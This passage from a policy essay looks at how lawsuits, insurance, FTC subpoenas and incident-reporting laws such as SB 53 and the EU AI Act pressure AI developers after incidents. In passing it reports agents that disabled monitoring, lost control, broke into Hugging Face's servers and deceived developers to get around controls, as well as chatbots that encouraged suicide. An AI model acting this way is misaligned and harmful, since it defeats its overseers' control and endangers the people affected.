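The other nine states have a broader complaint. Florida sued first, in June, naming both OpenAI and Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to users including children. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and most of the examples concern violence, suicide, bad medical advice and children's data. The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa makes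 a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the inquiry to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents at the companies. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Axios reported later that month that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to the design of its models.

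None of these cases yet shows that legal pressure outlasts public attention, because the authorities acted while the incidents were still news. California sued four months after the break-in. A better test will be whether the states are still pursuing their claims in 2028 or 2029, when few voters are likely to remember the incidents.

### Injury suits over chatbots

Injured users and their families have been bringing claims for longer. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By December there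 were 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

What the families have to prove depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence. A federal judge in Florida agreed with the families' position in May 2025, in an early ruling against Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling.

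Other cases are proceeding separately. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

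Some evidence suggests that these suits change what companies do. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, about a year after a mother sued over her son's death, and agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September 2025 that OpenAI was working urgently on children's safety after a similar suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so these responses cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

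A court can also control a company's conduct directly. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, but the order meant it could not restore it before the hearing. The order protected one woman but did not require OpenAI to change its safeguards for anyone else.

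### How a premium keeps charging for an old incident

Insurance can turn one bad year into a cost that returns annually. An insurer estimates what a customer will cost from the customer's own record and the record of similar companies:

expected yearly loss = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average of similar companies

Z is the weight on the customer's own record. A common choice is n/(n + k), where n is the number of years on record and k reflects how much luck affects the losses. Suppose k is 3, similar companies lose $10 million a year, and a developer has lost $30 million in each of its first two years. Z is then 2/5, and the expected loss is $18 million. The developer pays $8 million more than its peers, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. After three more years, all without a loss, it still pays $1.25 million a year more than its peers, regardless of press coverage.

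Insurers can also make cover depend on safeguards, inspect customers, or refuse claims after gross negligence. But insurance also creates what economists call moral hazard: a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates.

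American anaesthetists are an encouraging example. In 1985 their professional society began studying insurers' malpractice claim files to find out what was going wrong, at about the time hospitals were adopting stricter patient monitoring. Deaths became much rarer, and inflation-adjusted premiums fell over the next two decades. Better equipment would have saved many of these patients even without insurers' help. Trout also lists failures, including insurers that underpriced policies to win customers and others that encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

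Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an average of $50 million a year. But if the developer's insurance policy pays out at most $300 million, the safeguard would save the insurer only $750,000 a year, and the premium would fall by about that much. Insurers also could not tell from a ten-year record which developers have the safeguard, because a developer with it has a 97.5% chance of avoiding the catastrophe over that period and one without it has a 95% chance.

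Trout thinks insurance could still help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors put little pressure on a company to prevent them. He proposes requiring the leading developers to buy insurance against these catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that they jointly own and that can inspect them all. He accepts that the market is unlikely to produce this arrangement without a law. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, but it did not fund the paper.

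### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risk. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the actual amount was lower. Insurers were reluctant to offer more because a fault in one model could harm thousands of customers at once.

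The insurance data company Verisk then supplied standard wording that any insurer could adopt. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three clauses for ordinary business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, had seen more and more insurers file to use the clauses.

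*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No insurer offered replacement cover in the "admitted" market, where state regulators approve policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many other policies do not mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects legal fights over the new exclusions.

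In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots, with the start-up Armilla assessing the models first. Such assessments give developers a reason to fix faults before anyone is harmed.

An exclusion does not necessarily make a company less careful. A rich developer without insurance bears the whole loss, so there is no moral hazard. But it has no insurer inspecting its test environments, and once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, any further damage costs its owners nothing. The standard exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the few that build the most advanced models. A business that has lost its cover may demand that its AI supplier agree to cover its losses, which would pass the cost back to the developer. A small business with little bargaining power will probably have to bear the risk itself.

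### Laws that require companies to report

Reporting laws can work even if nobody sues. The best evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft reported to the FTC in states that had just adopted a law with changes in other states, from 2002 to 2009. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) reports that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

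The true effect may be larger, because people who receive a notice are more likely to realise they are victims and complain. But the study cannot show how much of the reduction came from companies improving their security rather than victims watching their accounts. Only better security would mean that the laws had changed companies' conduct. Public AI incident reports would often not help people protect themselves, since a reader can do little about another company's escaped agent.

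Several newer duties could cover AI incidents.

| Duty | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, since December 2023 | A cyber incident that a listed company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
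| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

The four-day securities rule covers attacks on a company's own information systems, so a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's servers may have nothing to report under it. AI incidents seldom appear in any securities filings, so a rule that depends on what matters to shareholders is unlikely to lead companies to disclose many more.

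SB 53 applies specifically to AI, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test that went beyond its intended limits meets that description. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about two days of OpenAI's spending on its review.

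Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponement does not formally cover Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. Article 55, which covers models like OpenAI's, has applied since August 2025. Its accompanying voluntary code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

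### Telling a regulator instead of the public

A law that makes developers announce every incident could tire the public with a stream of mostly minor notices, which readers might learn to discount as people do false tornado alarms.

SB 53 and the EU rules largely avoid this by sending reports to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary each year. American aviation has used a similar design since 1976. Pilots and others send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Officials who read such reports regularly can also become numb to them, but they can at least sort them by severity and compare their number with the number of flights.

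Officials can also learn things that the public does not. According to the complaint summarised by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to California's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the rest may have been minor or still under review, but anyone relying on the company's voluntary disclosures would have known of no more than a third of the incidents.

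The waiver of penalties matters because disclosure can be expensive. The October suits quote OpenAI's own admissions, and Boone notes that Bonta's complaint uses the company's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. Protecting confidential reports from use in court would reduce this fear, but would also make it harder for victims to prove their claims. Confidentiality also means that a regulator that receives alarming reports and does nothing faces no public pressure to act.

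### Who answered for AI harms up to 2025

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined how companies responded to the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors had tried to mark official responses from the companies responsible, and had marked 163 reports across 48 incidents. Only 5 of the 163 reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest were mostly quotes given to journalists or reactions from other people. None of the five statements explained in any detail what the company had learned or would do differently.

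Seven of the incidents with responses involved harm to users of a system that a large technology company had both built and operated. In three, authorities held the company to account under existing laws, such as those on trading and data protection. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Seven cases are far too few to measure an effect, and regulators may have chosen the clearest violations. But the pattern fits the contrast between Cruise, which needed a permit, and Tesla, which did not.

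The victim's power also seems to matter. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Courts can give individuals some of this power. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

Incidents with no identifiable culprit, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents that drew a response. Parents and legislators often responded because victims had nobody to sue. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the state committed to drafting new criminal laws and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. So the lack of a legal remedy can create political pressure.

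Richards and colleagues also found that the number of articles attached to an incident depends on how long each volunteer searched, so it is a poorer measure of public attention than McGregor had hoped.

### Whether these costs depend on public pressure after all

Voters' anger helps produce reporting laws and state lawsuits, so a sceptic could say these costs only delay the effect of fatigue. Once the public loses interest, the industry can lobby for repeal, or for a smaller enforcement budget that few people will notice. There are already signs of this. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect. In 2025 American banking groups asked for the repeal of the four-day rule, and in December the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed on an AI writing company a year earlier. That month President Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The bills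 pending in Congress might never pass.

The objection is weaker against ordinary injury claims. California's nuisance statute dates from 1872, and a grieving family can sue whether or not the public is interested. Changes in public opinion affect judges less than legislators, although California voters can remove judges. Most state attorneys general are elected, and they do follow public opinion, but those suing OpenAI come from both parties, so a change in one party's priorities would probably not end all the cases.

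Congress can take away even long-established rights to sue. In 2005, after dozens of cities had sued gun manufacturers, it shielded the industry from most claims over crimes committed with guns. It could do the same for AI developers, perhaps citing competition with China. Insurers would then have less liability to cover, so premiums would also do much less to encourage safety.

A rule that might be repealed still gives developers some reason to be careful. Suppose a law will cost a careless developer $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that cost has a present value of $100 million if the law is permanent, and about $50 million if there is a 10% chance each year that Congress will repeal it. The developer would still pay up to about $50 million to avoid the cost, unless it could get the law repealed for less.
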